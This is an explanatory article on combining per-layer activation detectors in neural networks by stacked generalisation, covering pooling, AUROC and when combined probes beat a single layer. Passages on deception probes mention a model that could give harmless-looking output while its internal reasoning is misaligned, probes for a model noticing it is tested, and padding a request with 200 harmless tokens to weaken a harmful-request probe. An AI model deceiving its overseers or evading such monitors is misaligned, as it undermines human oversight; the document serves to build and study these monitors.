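# Combining per-layer detectors with stacked generalisation

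## Layers, detectors and scores

A neural network transforms its input in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activation, to the next. A detector is a small classifier that takes a layer's activation and outputs a score, which estimates whether the input is of some unwanted kind, such as a picture altered to fool the network or a request for help making a weapon. Any layer can have a detector, so a network with forty layers can produce forty scores for one input. Stacked generalisation, which David Wolpert published in 1992, combines such scores by training a second classifier on them. Researchers have used it to reject manipulated pictures and to classify text from the activations of a language model.

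### What a layer produces

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one score for each class, such as ten scores for the ten digits. The first layer applies a function h₁ to the image x to produce its activation, z₁ = h₁(x). The second layer applies h₂ to that activation to produce z₂ = h₂(z₁), and so on until the last layer, which gives the class scores. Training sets the weights in each function. People who add detectors afterwards usually keep these weights frozen, so the network behaves as before.

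A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers are blocks with the same design. Each has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each block produces one activation per token, typically a vector of several thousand numbers. Some models have 30 blocks or fewer and others have 80 or more, as Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) explain in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Attention in these models is causal, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

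The activation at a given layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention and feed-forward steps have added up to that point, so neighbouring layers have much of their content in common. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed the direction from the average activation of ordinary posts to the average activation of posts about self-harm at every layer of four small language models. They compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. A detector fitted at an early layer is therefore of little use at a late one, and each layer needs its own.

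### What detectors look for

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind absent from the training data. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) describe natural changes, such as values missing because a sensor failed, and deliberate changes by an attacker as two ways of breaking the same assumption, that the data a network meets in use resemble the data it learned from. Natural data fill only a small region of the space of possible inputs, so many detectors for these two kinds of input measure how far an activation lies from the region that training examples occupy. Such detectors can work without examples of attacks.

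A request for a dangerous recipe may look normal as text. The usual detector for harmful requests is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training the probe requires labelled examples of both harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score an exchange token by token while the model is still writing its answer.

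A deception detector has to flag the model's own output. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring outputs alone is not enough, because a model could produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. Labelling examples also requires a definition of deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) limit it to statements that the model believes to be false. This excludes statements that are true but misleading, and includes a true statement if the model believes it is false. It is hard to establish what a model believes, so for their training data they mostly use cases where the statement contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.

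### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A base detector reads only one layer and outputs a layer score. In the simplest case the score is a single number, and a higher number means the input is more suspicious. The detector flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of target inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags.

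The table gives invented scores for ten inputs, four of them targets.

| Input | Kind | Score | Ordinary inputs ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | target | 0.95 | 6 |
| B | target | 0.85 | 6 |
| C | ordinary | 0.80 | – |
| D | target | 0.70 | 5 |
| E | ordinary | 0.60 | – |
| F | target | 0.40 | 3½ |
| G | ordinary | 0.40 | – |
| H | ordinary | 0.30 | – |
| I | ordinary | 0.20 | – |
| J | ordinary | 0.10 | – |

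With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags A, B, C and D. These are three of the four targets and one of the six ordinary inputs, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 removes the false positive but also misses the target D, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%. At 0.35, the detector flags every target and half of the ordinary inputs.

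Each threshold gives one such pair of rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains that this area is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random ordinary input. It can be computed by hand by pairing each target with each ordinary input and counting 1 if the target scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The ten inputs make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the last column of the table adds up to 20½, so AUROC is 20.5 / 24, or about 0.85. A detector that scores inputs at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every target above every ordinary input gets 1.

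AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors from different layers even when each layer's scores have their own scale. However, it doesn't account for how rare the targets are. If one input in a thousand is a target, the detector in the table, at a threshold of 0.65, raises more than 200 false alarms for each target it catches. A measured AUROC is also only an estimate. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans gave an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. On a test set of that size, a gap of 0.01 between two layers is very little evidence that one is better.

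### Pooling: one vector per layer

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, but most detectors expect one vector per layer. One of the models that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied has 28 layers and activations of 3,072 numbers, so a post of 100 tokens produces 2,800 vectors, or 8.6 million numbers. Pooling reduces each layer's vectors to one.

Suppose a text has three tokens whose activations at some layer are (1, 0), (3, −2) and (2, 5). Last-token pooling keeps (2, 5) and discards the others, because with causal attention only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. Mean pooling averages the vectors and gives (2, 1). It weights all tokens equally, so a signal present in only a few of them gets diluted. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate and gives (3, 5), which is not the activation of any of the three tokens. It preserves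 a strong signal from a single token, but it is sensitive to outliers.

Some researchers score every token and then pool the scores, rather than pooling the activations first. The order makes no difference for a linear probe with mean pooling, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation, but it does affect the result with max pooling.

The best rule depends largely on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained detectors for several behaviours on one 32-layer model. Whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that bad advice could do serious damage, tends to depend on the whole conversation. On real conversations, detectors that used every token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for those that used the last token. For sycophancy, which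 here means agreeing with a user's false claim, a last-token detector did best, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the mean-pooled detectors did worst. The replies in that dataset followed a template and differed only near the end.

Results on max pooling differ, perhaps because researchers fitted their detectors differently. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found it worse than the last token in all six of their comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.10 AUROC. They had fitted each detector on last tokens but then applied it to every token of the text and kept the highest score, and this mismatch may explain the loss. Hazenoot and colleagues, who pooled the same way for fitting and testing, used detectors to recognise sentences about environmental, social or governance matters in company reports and news. Max pooling did best on two of the three topics.

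*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an F1 of 86.3, compared with 84.1 for the mean and 80.6 for the first token. F1 combines the share of targets caught with the share of flags that are correct, here on a scale of 0 to 100. But the last token is also the easiest for a user to control, and adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of a request lowered the F1 to 81.5.

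### One decision from many layers

Pooling still leaves one vector per layer, so a typical language model has 30 to 60 possible detectors. Nobody can say in advance which will be best. In Bajwa and Poesio's model, the best detector was at layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. For self-harm posts, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that the best layer was at or next to the end in all four of their models. The best layer can also depend on model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* looks for signs in the activations that a model is being tested. In two model families, a linear probe finds these signs most easily at a late layer in small models and at an early layer in large ones.

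A sensible middle layer often performs almost as well as the best one, so it is a demanding baseline for any combination. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each of three models. For telling true answers from false ones in a 32-layer Llama model, AUROC rose from 0.886 at layer 4 to 0.960 at layer 14, then fell to 0.937 by layer 28. Across all their models and concepts, AUROCs for layers from three eighths of the depth upward stayed within 0.04 of one another. The choice of layer also seems to matter little for detecting deception. Among the 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance, while the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to produce the training data explained 70.6%. However, those probes came only from layers 20, 25 and 31, so the comparison leaves out the early layers, where Sadeghi and Becker saw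 the largest losses.

The simplest method is to use only the layer that performs best on validation data. The next simplest is to average the scores from several layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues train one probe at each of six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and average their scores. Averaging weights poor layers as heavily as good ones, so they drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher (guessing on balanced data gives a loss of about 0.69).

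Another option is to train one probe on several layers at once, without separate scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this by concatenating the layers' activations into one long vector. With all 28 layers of the model mentioned above, the probe would have 86,016 weights to learn.

A learned combination of scores is far smaller. Hazenoot and colleagues fit a linear classifier at every layer but the earliest, which gives 31, 35, 39 and 59 scores in their four models. They then combine the scores by stacked generalisation, training a logistic regression with one weight per layer. Learned combinations can also use the activations themselves. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026) reports that weighting summary vectors from all layers of an image model raised accuracy over standard linear probing by an average of 5.54 percentage points across 20 datasets. The task was ordinary image classification,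 so the result is encouraging for detectors but is not evidence about them.

### The three parts of a combined detector

Crecchi and colleagues wrote *FADER* mainly to make detectors faster, but the paper begins with a scheme that fits most earlier defences against adversarial examples and also applies to other targets. The scheme has three parts: a base detector φ at each chosen layer, a combiner σ that takes the detectors' scores, and a final rule ω that accepts or rejects the input.

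A network that recognises handwritten digits might have detectors at three of its layers. Each base detector outputs ten scores, one per digit, that measure how closely the layer's activation resembles that of a natural picture of that digit. Low scores are therefore suspicious here, whereas high scores are suspicious in the table above. The three detectors together produce 30 scores. For an ordinary picture of a 7, each detector should give a high score for 7 and low scores for the other digits. An altered picture might still resemble a 7 at the first of these layers but a 1 at the last, or it might not resemble any particular digit. The combiner turns the 30 scores into ten final scores, one per digit. A digit's final score should be high only when the layers support that digit.

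The final rule adds an eleventh entry, "reject", whose score is a fixed threshold θ. If no digit scores higher than θ, the system rejects the picture. The scheme allows the network's own answer to count at this stage, but its weight is zero in all the defences that Crecchi and colleagues reviewed, so only the combiner's scores affect the decision. The builder sets θ on clean data, for instance at the level where the system rejects one ordinary picture in ten. This fixes the false positive rate on data of that kind but does not determine the true positive rate, which can only be measured with examples of the target. When the task is only to flag or not to flag, as with harmful requests, the system needs just one number per layer, one number from the combiner and one threshold.

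Earlier defences differ mainly in their detectors and combiners. Several attach a detector to a single layer, so they need no combiner. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, by Papernot and McDaniel, compares an activation with its closest training examples at every layer and merges the results with a statistical test. Deep Neural Rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues, puts a support vector machine at each of several layers. Each of these classifiers scores an activation by its distance from selected training examples, and another support vector machine, trained by stacked generalisation, combines the scores.

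## Stacked generalisation step by step

The method for training the combiner comes from David Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992), which is about combining learning algorithms, not layers. When several algorithms suited the same data, the usual practice was to estimate the accuracy of each and keep the best. Wolpert proposed keeping them all and training another algorithm on their predictions for examples outside their training data.

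### Two levels

Wolpert calls an algorithm a generaliser if it takes a set of input–output pairs and a new input, and guesses the output for that input. Level 0 generalisers work on the original data. Their guesses become the inputs of a new dataset, the level 1 data, and a level 1 generaliser learns to predict the correct output from them.

Wolpert's example has five data points, each with three inputs and an output equal to their sum, such as (1, 2, 0) → 3 and (1, −2, 4) → 3. Two level 0 generalisers, G₁ and G₂, have to learn the rule from these points. Wolpert first sets aside the point (0, 0, 0) → 0, trains both generalisers on the other four, and uses each to predict the output at (0, 0, 0). If G₁ returns 0.4 and G₂ returns −0.1, the first level 1 example has the inputs 0.4 and −0.1 and the output 0. Repeating this for every point gives five level 1 examples, and the level 1 generaliser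 trains on those. G₁ and G₂ then train again on all five points. For a new input, G₁ and G₂ each produce a prediction, and the level 1 generaliser combines the two into the final answer.

Wolpert allows the level 1 inputs to include other numbers besides the guesses, such as the original input. He also describes a version with a single level 0 generaliser, in which level 1 estimates that generaliser's error and the system subtracts part of the estimate from the guess.

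### The same procedure for layers

The per-layer detectors are the level 0 generalisers, and the combiner is the level 1 generaliser. Wolpert mostly had in mind different algorithms trained on the same inputs, but per-layer detectors usually use the same algorithm, such as a linear probe, on different inputs, because each detector gets the activations of its own layer.

Leaving out one example at a time takes too long with thousands of examples. Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe the procedure with J folds, which are random parts of nearly equal size, and hold out one fold at a time. For N labelled examples and K layers of a frozen network, it looks like this:

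```
TRAINING
 1  for each example n and layer k:
 2      a[n,k] = pooled activation of layer k for example n
 3  split the N examples at random into J folds
 4  for each fold j:
 5      for each layer k:
 6          fit a detector d on a[n,k] and label y[n],
               for all n outside fold j
 7          for each n in fold j:
 8              Z[n,k] = d(a[n,k])        (out-of-fold score)
 9  fit the combiner C on the rows Z[n,1..K] and labels y[n]
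10  for each layer k:
11      fit the final detector D[k] on a[n,k] and y[n], for all n

USE, for a new input x
12  for each layer k:
        z[k] = D[k](pooled activation of layer k for x)
13  return C(z[1], ..., z[K])
```

A detector tends to score its own training examples too well, which is why the combiner has to learn from out-of-fold scores.

The large network runs only once per example, in line 2, and the later steps use stored activations. Lines 6 and 11 together fit K × (J + 1) detectors, so the 31 layers that Hazenoot and colleagues use in their Llama model need 186 detectors with five folds. To test the procedure, they run it five times, each time on 1,600 of their 2,000 sentences, for a total of 930 detectors. Leaving out one sentence at a time would require 49,631 detectors per run. With five folds, their probe runs took a median of 43 minutes per model and topic on three to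 five consumer graphics cards.

The detectors in line 6 differ from those in line 11. With five folds, the combiner learns from the scores of detectors fitted on 80% of the data, but in use it receives scores from detectors fitted on all of it. The method assumes that the two sets of detectors behave alike. Wolpert points out that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on each held-out part of the data in turn, rests on the same kind of assumption. Using more folds makes the two sets more alike but takes more computation.

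Some systems use a single split instead of rotating through folds. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) fits a classifier for each layer of an image generator, then trains the combiner on a separate validation set. The classifiers don't need refitting, so the combiner gets scores from the same ones in training and in use, but it learns only from the validation examples. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) rotates through three folds, and also trains the image network on different pictures from those used for the detectors and the combiner.

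Standard software follows the pseudocode. By default, scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier* uses five folds and a logistic regression combiner, and it fits the final base models on all the data. It passes the same input table to every base model, so to combine per-layer detectors, the user has to put the activations from all layers side by side in that table and make each detector select its own columns. A "prefit" option skips the rotation through the folds and trains the combiner on the predictions of models the user has already fitted. The documentation warns of a very high risk of overfitting if those models were trained on the same data as the combiner. It also notes that the folds serve only to train the combiner, so measuring the finished system's accuracy requires further data.

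### Six examples and three layers

Suppose we want to detect harmful requests using detectors at an early, a middle and a late layer. We have six labelled requests, split into three folds of two. The out-of-fold scores in the table are invented.

| Request | Fold | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 (harmful) |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 (harmless) |
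| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 (harmful) |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 (harmless) |
| 5 | C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 (harmful) |
| 6 | C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 (harmless) |

Three detectors trained on requests 3 to 6 score requests 1 and 2. Another three, trained on requests 1, 2, 5 and 6, score requests 3 and 4, and the last three, trained on requests 1 to 4, score requests 5 and 6. For each request, the combiner receives only the three scores and the label, not the text or the activations.

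With a threshold of 0.5, the early-layer detector misclassifies requests 5 and 6, the middle-layer detector misclassifies 3 and 4, and the late-layer detector misclassifies only 6.

### Selection and averaging as special cases

Picking the best layer by cross-validation uses the same three-column table. It adds up the squared differences between each column and the labels, and keeps the column with the smallest total. Wolpert points out that this is a level 1 generaliser, though one that can only copy one of its inputs. Plain averaging is also a level 1 generaliser, but it ignores the level 1 data altogether. Wolpert calls both "extraordinarily dumb". A weighted average is slightly less restricted, since it fits one weight per column to the data.

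The next table shows the three rules applied to the six requests. The weights in the last row minimise the squared error.

| Rule | Weights (early, middle, late) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |
| Plain average | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.116 |
| Fitted weights | 0.04, 0.46, 0.64 | 0.101 |

If the refitted detectors score a new request at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the best single layer gives 0.4 and lets it through. The plain average is 0.6 and the fitted combination gives about 0.65, so both flag it.

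The fitted weights were bound to have the lowest error on these six requests, because the least-squares fit could also have produced 0, 0, 1 or three equal weights if either had given a lower error. The fitted weights may not do better than those rules on new requests, since six examples are very few for estimating three weights.

Current methods lie along this range. Hollinsworth and colleagues go slightly beyond a plain average by dropping weak layers. *Evaluation without Generation* tests a plain average, a weighted average and stacking on the same classifiers. Each classifier outputs probabilities for three classes: safe images, adult sexual images and child sexual abuse material. With ten layers, the plain average would have no weights to learn, and the weighted average would have ten weights that must add up to one. The stacked combiner is a logistic regression on all the class probabilities,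 so it would have 90 weights and three constants. It can, for example, give a layer more weight for one class than for another.

Wolpert thought the simple rules wasted information. He argued that predicting the right answer from the level 1 data is an ordinary learning problem, and that nobody would solve such a problem with a rule that can only copy one input. He therefore expected better level 1 generalisers to bring large gains.

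### The text-to-phoneme experiment

Wolpert tested this on a task from NETtalk, a 1980s neural network that learned to read English aloud. The input is a window of seven letters, and the correct output is the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle letter. He used 5,114 windows for training and 2,189 for testing, all from transcripts of informal speech.

He deliberately gave each of his three level 0 models very little information. All were nearest-neighbour models, which find similar training examples and predict from their answers. The first compared windows only by the letter before the middle, the second only by the middle letter and the third only by the letter after it. They got 507, 1,520 and 540 of the test windows right, or 23%, 69% and 25%. The level 1 generaliser was another nearest-neighbour model, which took the three predicted phonemes as inputs. The stacked system got 1,926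 windows right, or 88%. Compared with the middle-letter model, which cross-validation would have picked, stacking cut errors from 669 to 263.

The two models with accuracies of about 25% help so much because each reads only one letter, so its guess gives the level 1 generaliser a good idea of which letter it was. A *c*, for instance, usually sounds like *s* before an *e* and like *k* before an *a*. The model that reads the following letter will generally be wrong about the *c* in both cases, but if its guesses for *e* and *a* differ, the level 1 generaliser can learn which sound goes with which guess. A combiner can therefore use a base model that is nearly always wrong, if its errors are consistent.

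The experiment shows that stacking can combine partial views of an input, which was its purpose. Wolpert did not try to beat models that read all seven letters, and he did not compare the stacked system with one model that reads the same three letters directly. For layers, the equivalent comparison would be with a single probe on the concatenated activations, so the experiment is no evidence that stacking would beat such a probe.

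### How layers differ from letter slots

Each letter slot holds something that the others lack, since nobody can work out the fifth letter for certain from the fourth. Layers are not separate in this way, because each one builds on the one before. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the formal consequence. If Y is the label and Hₖ is the activation at layer k, then

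I(Y; Hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Hₖ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Whether a picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can reveal more of that bit than the pixels do.

Late layers are nevertheless often easier to use. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio had pooled each feature over the whole picture, which probably handicaps the early layers. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains that the information about the label can only shrink with depth, but what remains becomes easier to separate with a linear boundary, so a linear probe's estimate of that information can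 rise.

Layers can complement each other only because the detectors are limited. A perfect detector on the first layer would make all the others unnecessary. Real detectors are simple and have limited training data, so it matters which information is easy to read from each layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier work that reconstructed pictures from activations and found that shallow layers keep photographic detail, while deeper ones increasingly keep only what stays the same when such details change.

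The inequality applies to a layer's full output across all tokens, so pooled activations of a language model are a partial exception. With last-token pooling, a late layer's vector can contain information that an early layer's vector lacks, because attention has moved it there from other tokens. Pooled layers are therefore slightly more like letter slots than whole layers are.

Even so, a set of layer detectors is close to what Wolpert advised against. He wanted level 0 generalisers of very different types, "not just simple variations of one another". He thought a second model was worth adding only if the two guesses together give more information about the correct answer than the first one alone. Linear probes on neighbouring layers often add little to each other. Hazenoot and colleagues found their layer scores so correlated that the combiner's weights were unstable across folds, so they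 do not treat a large weight as a sign that the concept is located at that layer.

### "Black art" and the lack of guarantees

Wolpert called much of the method "black art". There were no firm rules for choosing the level 0 generalisers, the level 1 generaliser or the numbers to pass between them, and he relied on prior knowledge of the problem. Ting and Witten later studied which type of level 1 generaliser to use and what form its inputs should take. They got their best results by passing on the level 0 models' confidence in each class, not just the class they chose. For a layer detector, that means passing on the score instead of a yes or no. Their study does not help with choosing layers, because they combined three different algorithms trained on the same inputs.

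Wolpert recommended stacking for almost any real-world problem, but added in a footnote that there are "no guarantees". Any finite set of examples is compatible with many underlying rules, so no method can be best for all of them. In some cases, a single level 0 model would do better than the stack.

Wolpert gives an example of how stacking can do harm. Suppose there is one level 0 model, which is right 70% of the time whatever it guesses, and each guess has only one possible alternative, which is correct the other 30% of the time. The best policy is always to accept the model's guess. But a level 1 generaliser that follows the majority of its training examples will sometimes learn to reverse a guess, because most of the few examples with that guess happened to be errors. With one example per guess, this happens 30% of the time, and the accuracy of the whole system drops from 70% to 58%.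 Accuracy is 61% with three examples per guess and 67% with eleven. His remedy is a level 1 generaliser that draws on many examples at once and changes its output smoothly.

Later theory gives a guarantee for a restricted form of stacking, the Super Learner. According to *Accurate cancer phenotype prediction with AKLIMATE*, if the loss on any single example has a fixed upper limit, then with enough data the combination performs as well as the best base model. If the combiner is also limited to a weighted sum with no negative weights, it approaches the best combination of that kind. *Machine learning in causal inference for epidemiology* reports a similar result for weighted averages. These results apply to very large samples, so a stacked detector trained on a few hundred examples can still perform worse than the best single-layer detector. They also assume that new inputs come from the same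 distribution as the training data, and attackers have good reason to use inputs that don't.

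## Why a combination can beat the best single layer, and when it cannot

A second layer helps only if its detector makes partly different mistakes from the first layer's. Under some simplifying assumptions, how much it helps depends on how well each layer separates targets from ordinary inputs and how strongly the two layers' scores are correlated.

### Two Gaussian layer scores

Suppose two base detectors give each input the scores s₁ and s₂. Among ordinary inputs, each score follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among targets, the scores are also Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but their means are d₁ and d₂, the layers' separations. Within each class, the two scores have correlation r. When r is high, an ordinary input that looks suspicious at one layer tends to look suspicious at the other.

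At the first layer, a random target scores d₁ higher on average than a random ordinary input, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2. The layer's AUROC is therefore Φ(d₁/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

A linear combiner computes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. The mean of this sum is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ higher for targets than for ordinary inputs, and its variance within each class is w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation of the combined score:

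d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂)

The weights that maximise d are proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ for the first layer and d₂ − r·d₁ for the second. Putting them into the formula gives

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²),

and the AUROC of the combination is Φ(d/√2).

This model has long been used in medical testing, where the scores are blood markers. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, use it to study what a second marker adds to a first. Under the model's assumptions, no other rule, linear or not, beats the best weighted sum. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, show that the same weights give the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, so the best weights don't depend on the threshold.

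The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

d² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The part of s₂ that s₁ predicts is r·s₁. The remainder, s₂ − r·s₁, is uncorrelated with s₁ and has variance 1 − r², and its mean differs by d₂ − r·d₁ between the classes. The last term is therefore the squared separation of this remainder. This term is never negative, so the best combination is never worse than the first layer alone. It is zero when d₂ = r·d₁, which happens if the second score is the first with noise added.

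### A worked example

Alone, a stronger layer with d₁ = 1.5 has an AUROC of 0.856, and a weaker one with d₂ = 1.2 has an AUROC of 0.802. The table shows the AUROC of the two combined at different correlations.

| r | Best weights (stronger, weaker) | Best d | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.80 | 1.92 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0.71 | 1.76 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
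| 0.5 | 1, 0.50 | 1.59 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1.50 | 0.856 | 0.843 |
| 0.95 | 1, −0.625 | 1.66 | 0.880 | 0.833 |

At r = 0.2, combining the layers raises AUROC by 0.037 over the stronger layer alone. The gain is larger at the strict thresholds needed to detect rare targets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the stronger layer detects 20% of targets and the combination detects 29%.

At r = 0.8, which equals d₂/d₁, the gain is zero. A plain average gives a d of about 1.42, which is worse than the stronger layer alone. In this example, averaging helps only if the correlation is below 0.62. For any pair of layers with a correlation of 0.8, the weaker layer needs about 90% of the stronger layer's separation before a plain average beats the stronger layer.

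Hollinsworth and colleagues apply a loss limit of 0.6 to each layer separately before averaging, so the limit doesn't account for correlation between layers. All six layers of their final linear probes passed, with a highest loss of 0.51, but this is no evidence that the average beats the best of the six.

Adding more layers does not get around the correlation. If K layers all have the same separation d and every pair has the same correlation r, the plain average is the best combination, and its separation is

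d × √(K / (1 + (K − 1)·r)).

As K grows, this approaches d/√r. With d = 1.5 and r = 0.8, the AUROC is 0.856 for one layer, 0.868 for two and 0.879 for ten, and it can't exceed 0.882 however many layers are added.

Medical researchers have found the same limit. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, began with a study that added 27 markers for ovarian cancer to the standard one, CA-125. Many of the 27 predicted the disease well by themselves, but together they added little. Pinsky and Zhu conclude that a marker positively correlated with the main one is unlikely to add much, even if it is good alone, whereas a negatively correlated marker can always add something. Repeated measurement of one process is a closer parallel to successive layers. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* combines scans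 that track how quickly a meal leaves the stomach, and reports that the potential gain diminishes once the correlation reaches about 0.7.

### Negative weights

In the last row of the table, combining the layers helps again because the weaker layer gets a negative weight. At r = 0.95 the two scores share most of their noise, so subtracting part of the weaker score removes more noise than signal.

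A layer that is useless alone can help in the same way. If d₂ = 0, the formula reduces to d = d₁/√(1 − r²), so at r = 0.8 a separation of 1.5 becomes 2.5 and AUROC rises from 0.856 to 0.961. Bansal and Pepe give the medical example of a baseline measurement, which may be uninformative about a disease until a doctor subtracts it from the current measurement. Similarly, a late layer's score might rise with both the harmfulness and the length of a text, while an early layer's score rises only with length. Subtracting the early score would then correct the late one for length.

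Such a gain depends on knowing r accurately. Suppose a combiner has learned the weights for r = 0.95, but the true correlation among new inputs is 0.9. The separation falls to 1.46, which is below that of the stronger layer alone. If the true correlation is 0.8, the separation falls to 1.2, and the combination is no better than the weaker layer. The standard error of an estimated correlation of 0.95 is about 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.007 with 200, so sampling error in r is mainly a problem in small datasets. The correlation can also change if the inputs change.

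Bansal and Pepe tested how much data it takes to find useful pairs of this kind. Each run used 100 antibody measurements from patients with colon cancer and healthy people, with 70 people for training and 70 for testing. A narrow search considered only pairs from the ten measurements that did best individually, while a broad search tried all 4,950 pairs, including those with a measurement that looked useless alone. The broad search's top pair beat the narrow search's in only 22% of 100 runs. On simulated data from 500 people, however, the broad search found a pair with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the narrow search. That pair combined a marker with an AUROC of 0.7 and a marker that was useless alone but had a correlation of 0.95 with the first. Several hundred examples can thus be enough to learn a negative weight, provided that new inputs follow the same distribution.

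### What later layers add

The formula takes the correlation as an input and doesn't show why a later layer should add anything. Since no layer holds more information about the label than the one before it, the benefit has to come from what limited detectors can extract from each layer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the detector's limits into account. They choose a family of detectors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in an activation is how much it lowers the best average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label) that any member of the family can achieve. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, processing can create usable information. In their example, an encrypted message has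 the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it.

For example, suppose the input to a network is two random bits, a and b, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The input determines the label, so it contains one full bit of information about it. But a linear probe on a and b can do no better than assign every input a probability of ½, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes |a − b|, which the probe could not compute itself, a linear probe on that layer can predict the label perfectly, and the usable information is one bit.

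Even an untrained layer can make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Most of the improvement came from the first step that sets negative numbers to zero, an operation that no linear probe can perform.

A more powerful detector on an early layer could do these steps itself, but it would have to learn them from the labelled examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound is looser for richer families of detectors. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) shows that, with a finite training set, even a classifier that approaches the best possible accuracy as its training data grow can benefit from a step that first reduces the number of dimensions. The network's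 own layers learned their processing from far more data than a typical detector builder has.

A layer can also discard information. If it computes |a − b| and passes on nothing else, a probe can no longer read a from its output. Targets visible in a can then be detected only before this layer, and targets visible in |a − b| only after it. A system that has to catch both needs two detectors, one before the layer and one after it.

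A weighted sum of linear probe scores is itself a linear function of the concatenated activations from all the layers. Stacking linear probes with a linear combiner therefore can't represent anything that a single linear probe on those activations couldn't. Stacking may still come closer to a good solution when data is limited, because the combiner has only one weight per layer to learn.

### Layers that catch different targets

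So far, every target has raised both scores by the same average amounts. Combining the scores can help much more when there are several kinds of target. Suppose half the targets have a separation of 3 at an early layer and none at a late one, and the other half have the reverse. Suppose also that the two scores are uncorrelated within each kind and that the false positive rate is 5%.

| Rule | Targets caught |
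|---|---|
| Either layer alone | 48% |
| Plain average of both scores | 68% |
| Flag if either score passes a higher threshold | 86% |

The average does worse because noise from one layer dilutes a strong signal at the other. The last rule is not linear, so no linear combiner can reproduce it.

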